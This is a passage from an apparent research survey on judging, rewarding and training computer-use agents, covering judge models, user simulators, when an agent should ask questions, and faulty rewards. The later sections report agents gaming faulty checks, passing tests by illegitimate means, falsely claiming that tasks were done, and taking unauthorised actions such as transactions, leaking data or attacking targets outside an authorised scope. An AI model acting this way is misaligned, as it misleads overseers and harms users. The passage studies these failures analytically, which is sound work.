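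Many of the judge model's errors came from relying on the agent's own account of what it had done. In one task, the agent was supposed to open the product in the second row and second column but opened one from the first row. It wrote that it had found the right product, and the judge marked the choice as correct.

WebJudge later reached a precision of 82.0 percent on this collection, but it was stricter than the human judges. They judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55.1 percent of the tasks from WebArena, while WebJudge put the figure at 33.3 percent. Some of that strictness may be justified, because Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that the experts had marked as successes and considered 8 of them failures.

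They did not publish the Universal Verifier's precision on the collection. About 27 percent of the attempts in the collection succeeded, so if the verifier had the same error rates there as on the outside set, its precision would be about 76 percent. This projection is rough because error rates change with the agent and the tasks. It suggests that judges working from a record have improved since 2025, but by less than the fall from 45 percent to nearly zero implies.

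### Judges that open the application

Even a good judge can't determine whether the agent succeeded if the record of the run leaves out the decisive fact, such as whether the agent saved a file. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) describes designs ranging from models that read a record to judges that are themselves agents. An agent judge can open the application and check whether the file is there.

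Looking is often easier than doing. To buy a book, an agent must search for it, order it and pay, but a judge only has to find it on the order page. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a judge called VAGEN that starts with the cheapest evidence:

1. It reads the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may be mistaken.
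2. If that doesn't settle the matter, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If it still can't tell, it inspects the computer by running commands or using the mouse and keyboard.

Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN matched human labels on 92.9 percent of attempts by the same model on OSWorld-Verified and 93.4 percent of attempts by a much weaker agent. The best judges that only read the record of each attempt matched human labels on 84.7 and 86.7 percent, respectively.

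On the first set of attempts, VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps per verdict, compared with the agent's 28.5 steps on the task itself. If the steps take equally long, this checking keeps each computer busy for about 60 percent longer. VAGEN used fewer screenshots than a judge that received the last 15 (11.9 against 14.1), but it wrote about 50 percent more text.

A judge can also waste time looking for the wrong evidence. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a presentation that should have speaker notes on every slide. One slide without notes proves that the attempt failed, but GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of every slide and ran out of steps before reaching a verdict.

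Their remedy is to train the judge. A small model writes the checks and decides when to stop, while a second model, which they leave unchanged, carries out the inspection. During training, the judge receives these rewards:

| Verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| No usable verdict | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge would be right 90 percent of the time after inspecting the application. Inspecting then earns $0.9 \times 0.7 - 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.60$ on average. If the judge is right with probability $p$ from the record alone, deciding without inspecting earns $1.7p - 0.7$ on average. The two are equal at $p \approx 0.76$, so the judge should open the application only when $p$ is below that value.

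The judge can evaluate each finished attempt only once, because inspecting the computer can change its state and repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce that state. The full checkpoints described earlier could in principle restore it exactly, but Cui and colleagues considered them too slow and thought they would take too much storage.

The trained judge has 4 billion parameters. Averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks, it agreed with the benchmarks' checking programs 74.08 percent of the time, compared with 68.72 percent for GPT-5.4 with two worked examples. It also used 48 to 60 percent fewer tokens for inspection. Untrained judges with 1 and 2 billion parameters scored 51 and 62 percent, while those from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 all scored between 68 and 70 percent, so a larger model alone didn't help beyond 4 billion parameters.

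Most of the accuracy gain came from phone tasks. On desktop tasks, the trained judge scored 82.0 percent and GPT-5.4 without examples scored 81.9 percent, so the benefit there was mainly lower cost. On web tasks, even the trained judge agreed with the programs only 62.75 percent of the time.

These figures look much worse than VAGEN's, but Wang and colleagues compared their judge with checking programs, which also make mistakes. VAGEN's verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts agreed with human judgments 92.9 percent of the time, but with the programs' results only 83.1 percent of the time.

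A judge can also leave some attempts undecided. A different system with the same name, in *VeriCUA* (2026), gave a verdict on 78 percent of OSWorld attempts and was right on 88.7 percent of those. When the developers counted undecided attempts as failures, its false positive rate was 13.9 percent, compared with 27.9 percent for a judge using only screenshots and 25.9 percent for automatically written checking programs. Counting them this way also means that some successful attempts get no credit.

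*Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a similar judge that first proposes the conditions for success and then tests them with system commands, application tools and the screen. A judge can still be useful where a state checker exists. In *WebHarbor* (2026), the checker sets the official result and a judge with access to the checker's code and the site's database audits it. The judge can flag a suspicious result but can't change it.

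### What counts as done

Every figure in this section depends on someone's definition of success. Rosset and colleagues ask, "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" They assume that such a user cares mainly about the purpose of the request, and would forgive small inaccuracies, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not an invented fact.

This is a sensible rule, but it leaves a lot to interpretation. One of their own examples is a question about where the NeurIPS 2025 conference will be. The conference had a second venue in Mexico City, and reasonable people could disagree about whether an answer may leave that out. The shopping rule is also a choice. The face wash rubric rewards an agent for stopping before it commits the user to a purchase, although the user said to buy the product. The agent with the cereal also stopped before buying, but the experts in *AgentRewardBench* marked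 it as a failure.

People disagree about such cases. Two experts agreed on 89.3 percent of the attempts they both labelled for *AgentRewardBench*. The Browserbase annotators initially agreed on the outcome of 79.6 percent of attempts and on the process for 72.8 percent. Judge models also disagree. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model label 150 attempts, sorting failures into those caused by the agent, the checker or a broken task. The two models disagreed on the verdict or the category for 74 attempts, and two groups of people then reviewed all 74.

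It is tempting to treat human agreement as the highest score a judge could get, but that isn't quite right. Suppose every attempt has a correct verdict and each annotator independently finds it with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

For the Browserbase figure of 79.6 percent, $q$ is about 0.88. A perfect judge would match a single annotator 88 percent of the time and the majority, with a third annotator breaking ties, about 96 percent of the time. Before the annotators read its reasoning, the Universal Verifier matched them 79 percent of the time, so under this model it had plenty of room to improve.

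The model fails when annotators make the same mistake. If both had overlooked the cheaper Porsche, a judge that caught it would have been marked wrong. The model also fails when no single verdict is correct because people want different things, as the student and the consultant did with their two flights. More annotators would then show how opinions split, but a judge could at best learn to give the majority's verdict unless it had more information about the person who asked.

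## Asking the user and inferring preferences

An agent can find out what an instruction leaves out by asking the user, inferring the answer from the user's files and past behaviour, or doing the task and learning from the user's reaction. For the traveller who wants a flight under $400, the agent could describe the two flights and ask which to book, look at what the traveller booked last year, or book one and see whether the traveller complains. A complaint would come too late for this trip, but the agent could use it to choose a better flight next time.

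### When a question is worth asking

In the flight example, the slow flight A was $50 better for the student, who values an hour at $5, and the fast flight B was $125 better for the consultant, who values an hour at $30. Suppose the agent considers the two kinds of traveller equally likely. If it books A without asking, it loses $62.50 on average compared with the right choice. If it books B, it loses $25. B is therefore the better guess, and a question that identifies the kind of traveller is worth asking if it costs less than $25, where a minute of the consultant's time costs 50 cents.

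If the agent believes that the traveller is a student with probability $p$, the value of a truthful answer is

$$\min\bigl(50p,\ 125(1-p)\bigr).$$

The answer is worth the most, about $36, when $p$ is 71 percent and both guesses are equally bad. If the agent is 95 percent sure the user is a consultant, the answer is worth only $2.50.

The answer also has to be reliable. If travellers of both kinds give a misleading answer with probability $q$, an agent that follows their answers loses $87.5q$ dollars on average. Once $q$ exceeds 29 percent, even a free question is worse than booking B without asking. Few people know what an hour of their time is worth in dollars, so showing them the two flights would probably work better than asking for a number.

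A question from the agent takes the user time to answer, and it can also delay the task. Someone who hands over a travel booking and walks away may not see the question for hours, and the fare may rise in the meantime.

### Simulated users

Training runs can involve millions of attempts, too many for people to answer the agent's questions, so developers use the user simulators described earlier. These are given a few facts about each task and answer only when asked. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long workflows, uses one.

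In one task, the agent applies for a DS-2019, a visa document. The financial certificate on file shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. A careful agent stops, explains the shortfall and asks for a new certificate. The simulated user then supplies one with suspicious metadata, which the agent should also question. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application.

The benchmark scores the final state of the computer and files, as the Qwen team's training tasks do, so asking earns nothing by itself.

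A reward of this kind doesn't charge the agent for questions either. Suppose a guess leads to success with probability $g$, asking leads to success with probability $s$, and each question costs $c$ in reward. Asking then pays only if

$$s - g > c.$$

With $c = 0$, the agent benefits from any question that raises its chance of success even slightly. It also loses nothing by asking for information it could have looked up, unless the question uses up a turn it needs. A final-state reward can therefore teach an agent to ask questions, but it gives the agent little incentive to avoid unnecessary ones.

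Developers have mainly checked whether user simulators stay consistent with the facts they are given. For *OSWorld 2.0*, human annotators judged every response from three candidate models to be reasonable, and 95.83 percent of those from a fourth. The paper describes 20 test states for each of 20 tasks, or 400 responses per model. The check may have been much smaller, because no whole number out of 400 gives 95.83 percent, while 23 out of 24 does. The paper also labels only six tasks as requiring the agent to approach the user.

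In *iPrefBench*, a test of phone agents, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked 89 of the agents' questions and the simulator's answers by hand, and found 86 of the answers satisfactory. In two of the three failures, the agent asked a needless question and the simulator had to improvise because it had no prepared answer. In the third, the agent asked for the date, party size and restaurant for a reservation, and the simulator also gave the time.

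Real people constantly volunteer information, and they also misread questions, change their minds and reply "whatever's easiest". Neither check compared the simulators' answers with those of real users, so the high scores show only that the simulators follow their instructions, not that they behave like people. A simulator that never volunteers information is harder to work with than most people in that respect, but it is always available and never gets annoyed.

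Some evaluations also use one model in several roles. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the same Qwen model is the agent, the simulated user and, where the score needs one, the judge. An agent may find a copy of itself unusually easy to understand. This probably matters little when the answer is a date or a sum of money, but it could matter more when the user describes the kind of hotel they like.

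### Silent guesses and needless questions

Ning and colleagues measured both mistakes, asking too little and asking too much. Their 130 tasks take place on a fictional user's simulated iPhone, and the agent receives a log of 3,051 past events. Each missing detail is either *inferable* from that log or *ask-only*, known only to the user. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the log but has to ask for the time and party size.

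The table gives percentages. A request counts as needless if the agent could have inferred the answer, had already asked, or didn't need the information.

| Agent | Ask-only details it never asked about | Requests that were needless | Ask-only details it failed to get right | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.8 | 34.2 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.3 | 39.6 | 58.5 | 39.2 |
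| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1 | 22.9 | 59.9 | 36.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.1 | 25.0 | 60.7 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 74.3 | 39.6 | 66.8 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89.4 | 29.4 | 78.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.8 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 26.2 |

All seven agents asked far too little, yet between a quarter and two fifths of their questions were unnecessary. The fourth column is only a rough measure of wrong guesses, because a detail also counts against an agent that never finished the booking. Some guesses were right. Kimi K3 asked about only 16 percent of the ask-only details but got 39 percent of all such details right, even though the task writers had tried to choose answers that differed from the apps' defaults.

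The agents could operate the apps well enough. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6 percent of the required operations, such as making a reservation, counting those where it chose the wrong time or party size.

Ning and colleagues read through failed attempts and found two patterns in how agents failed to ask the user. Sometimes the agent didn't notice there was a decision to make. One agent, asked to book a round trip without being given dates, left the dates the app had already filled in. In other cases, the agent noticed the gap but guessed anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often wrote "should I ask?" in its reasoning and then decided against it.

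Visible obstacles had more effect, with agents asking 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the user's preferred option was unavailable. Training on fully specified tasks may be why agents seldom look for gaps in their instructions that don't block their progress.

A simple remedy is to make the agent look for gaps before it starts. Ning and colleagues added a step in which the agent reviews the request and the log, then asks about anything still unclear. Working back from their percentages gives these counts over the 130 tasks:

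| | Sonnet 5, usual | Sonnet 5, extra step | Qwen3.8-27B, usual | Qwen3.8-27B, extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-only details requested, of 113 | 29 | 96 | 24 | 78 |
| Needless requests | 19 | 130 | 10 | 50 |
| Tasks fully correct | 51 | 70 | 34 | 46 |

Sonnet completed 19 more tasks and made 178 more requests for information, or about nine requests for each additional success. For Qwen the figure was about eight. If each request takes the user ten seconds to answer, each additional success takes about a minute and a half of the user's time. That is worthwhile if it prevents the agent from booking the wrong flight, but not if it only prevents it from choosing the wrong playlist.

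### Preferences in files and history

Past behaviour can make a question unnecessary. Suppose the traveller once paid $60 extra for a flight that was three hours shorter. Taken at face value, this means they value an hour at $20 or more, which is enough to favour flight B.

But one booking is weak evidence. Suppose 90 percent of consultants and 20 percent of students would have made that choice, and the traveller was equally likely to be either beforehand. The chance that the traveller is a consultant then rises to $0.9/(0.9+0.2) \approx 82$ percent, and the value of asking falls from $25 to about $9. After a second such booking, the value of asking falls to about $2 if the two choices are independent.

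*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use this kind of evidence on a full desktop. The simulated computer belongs to Michael Scott, the office manager in the television comedy *The Office*, who is already logged in to 17 imitation websites. The computer holds 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food-delivery orders. The records are consistent, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in his bookings, bank charges, calendar and messages. The 184 tasks are based on requests from users of OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent.

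A judge model scores each task against 6.5 criteria on average. The *rubric score* gives partial credit, while a task is *perfect* only if the agent meets every criterion. Eleven tasks involve *pattern inference*, in which the agent must work out a habit that nobody has written down. In one, the user asks, "What do I usually tip on food delivery, in dollars and as a percent?"

| Model | Rubric score, all tasks | Perfect, all tasks | Rubric score, pattern inference |
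|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 55.4% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 39.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.1% | 29.3% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8% | 19.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion parameters | 42.5% | 7.6% | 35.9% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 7.0% | 2.7% | 6.1% |

The rubric score was much higher than the perfect rate for every model except the smallest. Opus earned more than four fifths of the available credit, but the user would have found something wrong or missing in 45 percent of the tasks. The larger Qwen model's rubric score was more than five times its perfect rate.

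On pattern inference, Opus did nine of the eleven tasks perfectly and GPT-5.5 did five. With so few tasks, each one changes the share done perfectly by nine percentage points. In their conclusion, Jang and colleagues list pattern inference among the hardest categories, but in their results it has the second-highest average rubric score of the six task types, and Opus scored higher on it than on any other type.

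These tasks are easier because the request tells the agent to look for a habit. An agent booking a flight, by contrast, has to realise for itself that the traveller's past seat choices matter. On the phone tasks, where the agent had to work out for itself what was relevant, Claude Opus 5 got 76.3 percent of the inferable details right.

Agents failed to look for information far more often than they invented facts about the user. Of the 884 failures that Jang and colleagues classified, 677 came from stopping too early or never opening a necessary application, and 31 came from made-up personal data.

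All six models could also type commands. *Qwen-CUA* reports scores on the same benchmark of 58.7 for its own agent and 62.0 for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 when both used only the screen, mouse and keyboard. Adding a command line shortened the Qwen agent's attempts from 63.6 to 49.1 turns but lowered its score to 55.1.

More of the user's history helps the agent only up to a point. On the phone tasks, Qwen3.8-27B got 35 percent of the inferable details right with no history and 63 percent with the 50 most relevant events. The full log brought no further improvement. As the history grew, the agent asked fewer needless questions, but the share of details it asked about among those it could learn only by asking also fell, from 33.6 to 21.2 percent. This may be because a long record of someone's habits makes a guess seem better founded than it is.

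History can also be out of date. In one kind of task in *iPrefBench*, the user mostly chose window seats in the past but has recently switched to the aisle. Agents handled preferences worse on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole, though there were only ten such tasks.

Real histories are probably harder to interpret than those in either benchmark. When the evidence for one of Jordan Avery's preferences was mixed, reviewers changed the data until it supported a clear answer. Michael Scott is also a famous character, so a model may know some of his habits from the programme. Real accounts contain gifts, purchases by family members and flights paid for by an employer. A consultant's business trips might be weak evidence of how they want to travel on holiday.

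### Users' reactions as a reward

*The Verification Horizon* proposes treating the user as the verifier, because the person who made the request can best judge whether the result is what they wanted. Users rarely give a score, but their next message often contains a judgment. "No, revert it" is a clear rejection, while moving straight on to a new request may be a sign of approval.

The Qwen team tested this on a coding assistant, using 125,528 recorded sessions with senior software engineers at its own company. A judge model labelled the user's reaction in each round as positive, neutral or negative and had to cite the words that supported the label. It also recorded whether the reaction was fair, since users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions.

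The group-relative method described earlier doesn't suit this kind of data. It needs many attempts at the same task, and no engineer will judge 16 versions of the same bug fix. The team instead adapted *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which can learn from single examples labelled good or bad. For each stretch $S$ of the assistant's work between two user messages, it computes

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)},$$

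where $y_t$ is a token, $h_t$ is everything before it, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. A positive $r$ means that the model has become more likely than the copy to produce that work. Training raises $r$ for work that users approved of and lowers it for work that they rejected, with less and less effect as the model moves further from a running average. The model simply imitates the neutral stretches.

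The method beat plain imitation of the same sessions on all five coding benchmarks. The success rate rose from 54.2 to 59.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.8 to 28.1 percent on an internal benchmark. Imitating only the work that users hadn't rejected did worse than imitating everything (37.2 against 41.8 percent, averaged over three benchmarks), so even the rejected work contained useful examples.

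These results are good evidence that reactions contain information about whether code is correct. They're weaker evidence for errands, because the benchmarks have fixed tests and don't measure whether the assistant learned what any particular engineer prefers. A travel agent that pooled all its users' reactions would learn only what most of them like, unless it kept track of each person's reactions or learned which signs distinguish the student from the consultant.

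Clear reactions are also sparse and mostly negative. After the opening request, 76.6 percent of reactions were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. Silence could mean that the user was satisfied, hadn't noticed a mistake or had given up. Users who react may also differ from those who don't. Senior engineers can explain what went wrong with code far better than most travellers can explain what went wrong with a holiday.

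Privacy is a more serious problem for errands than for code written at work. To judge a reaction to an email, the system needs the email and often the rest of its thread. The user might agree to share these for training, but the other people in the thread haven't been asked.

I expect the most important objection for training to be that users reward what pleases them, which may differ from what is right.

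*The Verification Horizon* argues that users are hard to fool because they judge by whether the work is useful to them. That is plausible for engineers, who can run the code, but a traveller who reads "this was the best flight available" will usually believe it. Even paid annotators overlooked the cheaper Porsche in the example from the previous section, and a user in a hurry would check less. Gains on coding benchmarks are some reassurance, because an assistant can't flatter a fixed test, but most errands have no such test to check the user's reaction against.

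### Confirmation before consequential steps

An agent asks a clarifying question to get missing information, and asks for confirmation so that the user can stop a particular action before it takes effect. Confirmation can be useful even when the instruction is complete, because the agent may have misread a price or chosen the wrong recipient. *Qwen-CUA* describes a browser extension in which the agent rents and configures a cloud computer, asking the user to confirm before consequential steps. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before making purchases or sending emails.

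Whether a confirmation is worth the interruption depends on the stakes. Let $e$ be the chance that the action is wrong, $d$ the chance that the user notices, $L$ the loss it would cause and $c$ the cost of the interruption. The confirmation pays if

$$e \, d \, L > c.$$

Suppose 2 percent of bookings are wrong, users notice 80 percent of the errors when asked to confirm, and a wrong booking wastes $395. Asking for confirmation then saves $6.32 on average, far more than the 50 cents that a minute of the consultant's time costs. If the possible mistake is moving an email to the wrong folder, which loses perhaps $1, asking saves less than 2 cents at the same rates.

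In OpenAI's early test of Operator, the agent made five potentially serious errors on 100 prompts. As a rough estimate, if it had asked for one confirmation per prompt and users had caught all five errors, it would have interrupted them 20 times for each error prevented. An agent that sends 40 emails a day and needs 30 seconds of the user's attention for each would take up 20 minutes of the user's day.

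Frequent confirmation requests can also make people careless. If users start approving requests out of habit and notice only 5 percent of errors, the saving from confirming the flight booking falls from $6.32 to about 40 cents, which is less than the interruption costs. Developers therefore have a reason to reserve confirmations for payments, messages and deletions, and to show the details most likely to be wrong, such as the recipient or the total price.

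When an agent asks for approval, even an attentive user can catch only the problems that are visible in the request. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a code project as instructed, but one of its files contained a secret access key. If the agent had asked "Upload the project now?", the user would presumably have said yes.

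## What training does with a faulty reward

A checker that tests only whether the upload happened would give full marks to the agent that uploaded the secret key. One such mistake does no harm in a sandbox, but training makes whatever scored well more likely, so a faulty check can lead the agent to repeat the behavior it wrongly rewarded. The damage depends partly on how often the check is wrong, and even more on whether the agent can learn to cause the error.

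### Random errors

Suppose a check passes failed attempts with probability $f$ and rejects successful ones with probability $m$, whatever else happened in the attempt. A success then earns $1-m$ on average and a failure earns $f$. Training learns from the gap between them:

$$(1-m) - f = 1 - f - m.$$

With a perfect check, the gap between the average rewards for success and failure is 1. With $f = 0.3$ and $m = 0.1$, a success receives 0.9 on average and a failure receives 0.3, so the gap is 0.6. The updates still point in the right direction on average, but the signal is weaker. Because the rewards vary about as much as before, the agent needs roughly $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many attempts for an equally clear signal. By this rough estimate, a five-day training run would take two weeks.

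Group-relative training divides by the spread of rewards, but that doesn't correct a faulty reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the sign of $1-f-m$ sets the direction of learning, where $f$ is the fraction of failures that are rewarded and $m$ is the fraction of successes that aren't. If $f$ were 0.6 and $m$ were 0.5, failures would be rewarded more often than successes, and training would make the agent worse.

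Models can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to the test results used to train a coding model. The model's best average test score was 0.892 when both error rates, $f$ and $m$, were 5 percent, and 0.893 when $f$ was 30 percent and $m$ was 15 percent. But it reached 0.781 even when both rates were 50 percent and the pass-or-fail result carried no information, which means much of the score didn't depend on that result. Nearly every setting was run only once.

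The formula can underestimate the harm from faulty rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. In one experiment, flipping the rewards for 40 percent of the questions lowered a model's final maths score only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. But another model collapsed at 30 percent, where the formula predicts only slower learning. False passes also did more harm than false rejections when the gap was the same.

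Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried to correct the reward for these errors. Their judge model saw only the instruction and the last screenshot. They estimated its error rates on separate tasks and replaced each verdict $\tilde r$ (1 or 0) with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{1-f-m}.$$

In the example, a pass becomes 1.17 and a rejection becomes −0.5, so successes again average 1 and failures average 0. The table shows the success rates of agents trained separately for each operating system.

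| Test | Before training | Uncorrected reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The judge was useful even without the correction. The further gain from correcting it is harder to interpret, because the correction treats false and real passes alike. It only shifts and rescales the rewards, so a larger learning rate might have had some of the same effect. In group-relative training, subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread would cancel the correction entirely unless it were applied afterwards.

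### Errors that the agent can repeat

Real checks tend to give the wrong result for particular outputs that an agent can learn to produce, such as the extra zero that the spreadsheet checker accepted.

Suppose an honest strategy completes the task 40 percent of the time. Under the check above, it earns

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54.$$

A behaviour that never completes the task but always passes the check gets a reward of 1, so training favours it. This incentive remains however skilled the agent becomes, because even a flawless honest agent would get only 0.9.

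The average error rate is a poor predictor of this. If the behaviour appears in one in a thousand failed attempts before training, it barely affects $f$, but $f$ climbs towards 1 as the behaviour spreads.

Running more attempts in parallel makes the behaviour likelier to turn up. If it occurs by chance in a share $\varepsilon$ of attempts, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

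$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.16 percent chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 attempts, and a 19 percent chance in an update with 2,048. In a run of two million attempts, it would occur about 200 times. If the behaviour wrongly passes the check and the other 15 attempts in its group fail, it gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a real success would. Tasks that are too hard or impossible are therefore especially risky, because few or no real successes are rewarded alongside the false ones.

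Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of faulty rewards on arithmetic problems, where they could always compute the right answer. With an accurate check, their small models improved from about 20 to 90 percent accuracy. Random errors and consistent false rejections mainly slowed them down. This was true even when the check rejected every answer in English, which one model got around by learning to answer in Chinese.

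Consistent false passes did lasting damage. When the check accepted answers that were only roughly right, nearly every attempt passed by about step 50 of 500, and real accuracy stopped improving too early. In another test, the check accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report 64.3 percent accuracy after training with one word and 0.6 percent with another, compared with 85.6 percent with an accurate check. The first word usually opened an ordinary worked solution, while the second appeared in a style of answer in which the model made up the result, and training reinforced that whole style.

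Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of wrong answers that the check accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct value. This lowered the check's initial error rate but made the outcome worse, probably because the errors all pushed the model in the same direction. A developer who chose the check with the lower error rate would have picked the more harmful one.

### Gaming in computer-use training

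The most direct measurement of how a faulty reward affects computer-use agents comes from Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*. They trained agents on OSWorld tasks using several judge models and compared the judges' verdicts with those of OSWorld's own checkers. When they trained with one of the judges, the share of attempts that the judge passed rose by 30.1 percentage points, while the share that the checkers passed rose by only 5.1 points.

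Some of that difference may come from good work that the checkers wrongly rejected. On another set of attempts, people reviewed 71 cases where the checkers and a strong judge disagreed, and they sided with the judge more often. But wrong rejections could explain a 25-point difference only if the checkers had rejected most of the agent's new successes.

Agents trained on the checkers themselves had the highest success rate on the practice tasks, but agents trained with the SeekJudge model did 3.3 points better on new tasks (standard error 1.15), as scored by those same checkers. Each type of task had at most 24 practice tasks, so the checker-trained agents may have overfit to them. SeekJudge also gave more detailed scores than pass or fail. With the two other judges, agents built on one base model did about as well as with the checkers, and agents built on the other did about 5 points worse.

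Agents don't always game a faulty reward. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training an agent on web tasks with judge models, and a manual inspection of the rewards found no substantial signs of gaming. The report suggests that computer tasks have more concrete goals than general writing does. Manual inspection would probably catch blatant gaming, but it could miss a gradual drift towards attempts that merely look finished.

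*Gaia2* (2026), a test of agents that use tools in a changing environment, reports that during reinforcement learning on search tasks, the agent learned to produce output that its judge wrongly accepted. Adding a general check of the output's style stopped this in later experiments.

Sumyk and Kosovan, and separately Wan and colleagues, have done training studies of agentic verification, although Gupta and Joshi write that none exist yet. Neither group added errors of a known size and type to see what a computer-use agent would learn.

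An agent can mislead a judge by mistakenly reporting that it completed a task. Sahu and Pandey describe an agent that tried to send an empty note on a copy of LinkedIn because it wrongly concluded that it had already typed the text. On a copy of the job site Indeed, it reported that the filter for remote work was on when it had never switched it on. The agent made both errors before Sahu and Pandey began training it. A judge that relied on the agent's account would reward such errors, and further training would strengthen the habit of reporting success without checking.

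### Passing the tests without doing the work

The best audits of this problem concern programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two collections of coding tasks, which found that the tests accepted a wrong solution on 25 to 28.5 percent of the tasks examined. Models' pass rates on the vulnerable tasks were also inflated across 134 public submissions.

An agent won't necessarily learn to exploit every such weakness. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, faulty coding tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged, and false passes didn't increase over 800 steps. The model had apparently found no exploit it could repeat across tasks.

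The Qwen team's coding agents found shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* reports that 28.57 percent of their results on three sets of software repairs passed by illegitimate means. On the training tasks, attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed more often than average (72 against 60 percent), so the reward favoured them. Attempts that interfered with the tests passed less often than average.

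The team then removed badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour during each attempt. Illegitimate passes fell to 0.56 percent, and legitimate ones rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. If both are shares of the same attempts, the total pass rate fell from 69 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the change had failed.

### Actions nobody asked for

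Agents also go beyond what was requested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of agents in realistic email, messaging, sales and other workplace software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the percentage of cases with each outcome, first with no extra instructions and then with a *confirmation policy*, a written instruction on when to get the user's approval.

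| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Private data sent out | 14.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes. The policy alone cut the older model's unauthorised transactions by four fifths without retraining. It helped Astra less, and did not reduce how often Astra sent out private data.

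After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also developed a test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope when honest work isn't succeeding. The model gets an extremely hard security challenge, and an answer is available on a system it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent.

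Astra solved only 1.3 percent of these challenges legitimately, so it rarely had an easier way to succeed. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to resemble the test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. So the result is some evidence that such penalties carry over to new situations.

The 0 percent figure covers only two planted systems, and a related test had a different result. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Stating a limit that the model might have been expected to infer made these attacks much rarer, though Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated and could behave differently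 on a real network.

None of these tests shows how much of the behaviour came from faulty rewards. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mainly to models being too eager to finish the task and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. A reward that depends only on finishing the task would encourage both.

### Penalties and better checks

The most obvious remedy is to subtract points for unrequested changes. Suppose the always-passing behaviour in the earlier example involves such a change. A detector catches it with probability $d$ and wrongly flags honest attempts with probability $a$. To make honest work pay better, the penalty $\lambda$ must satisfy

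$$\lambda > \frac{1 - 0.54}{d - a}.$$

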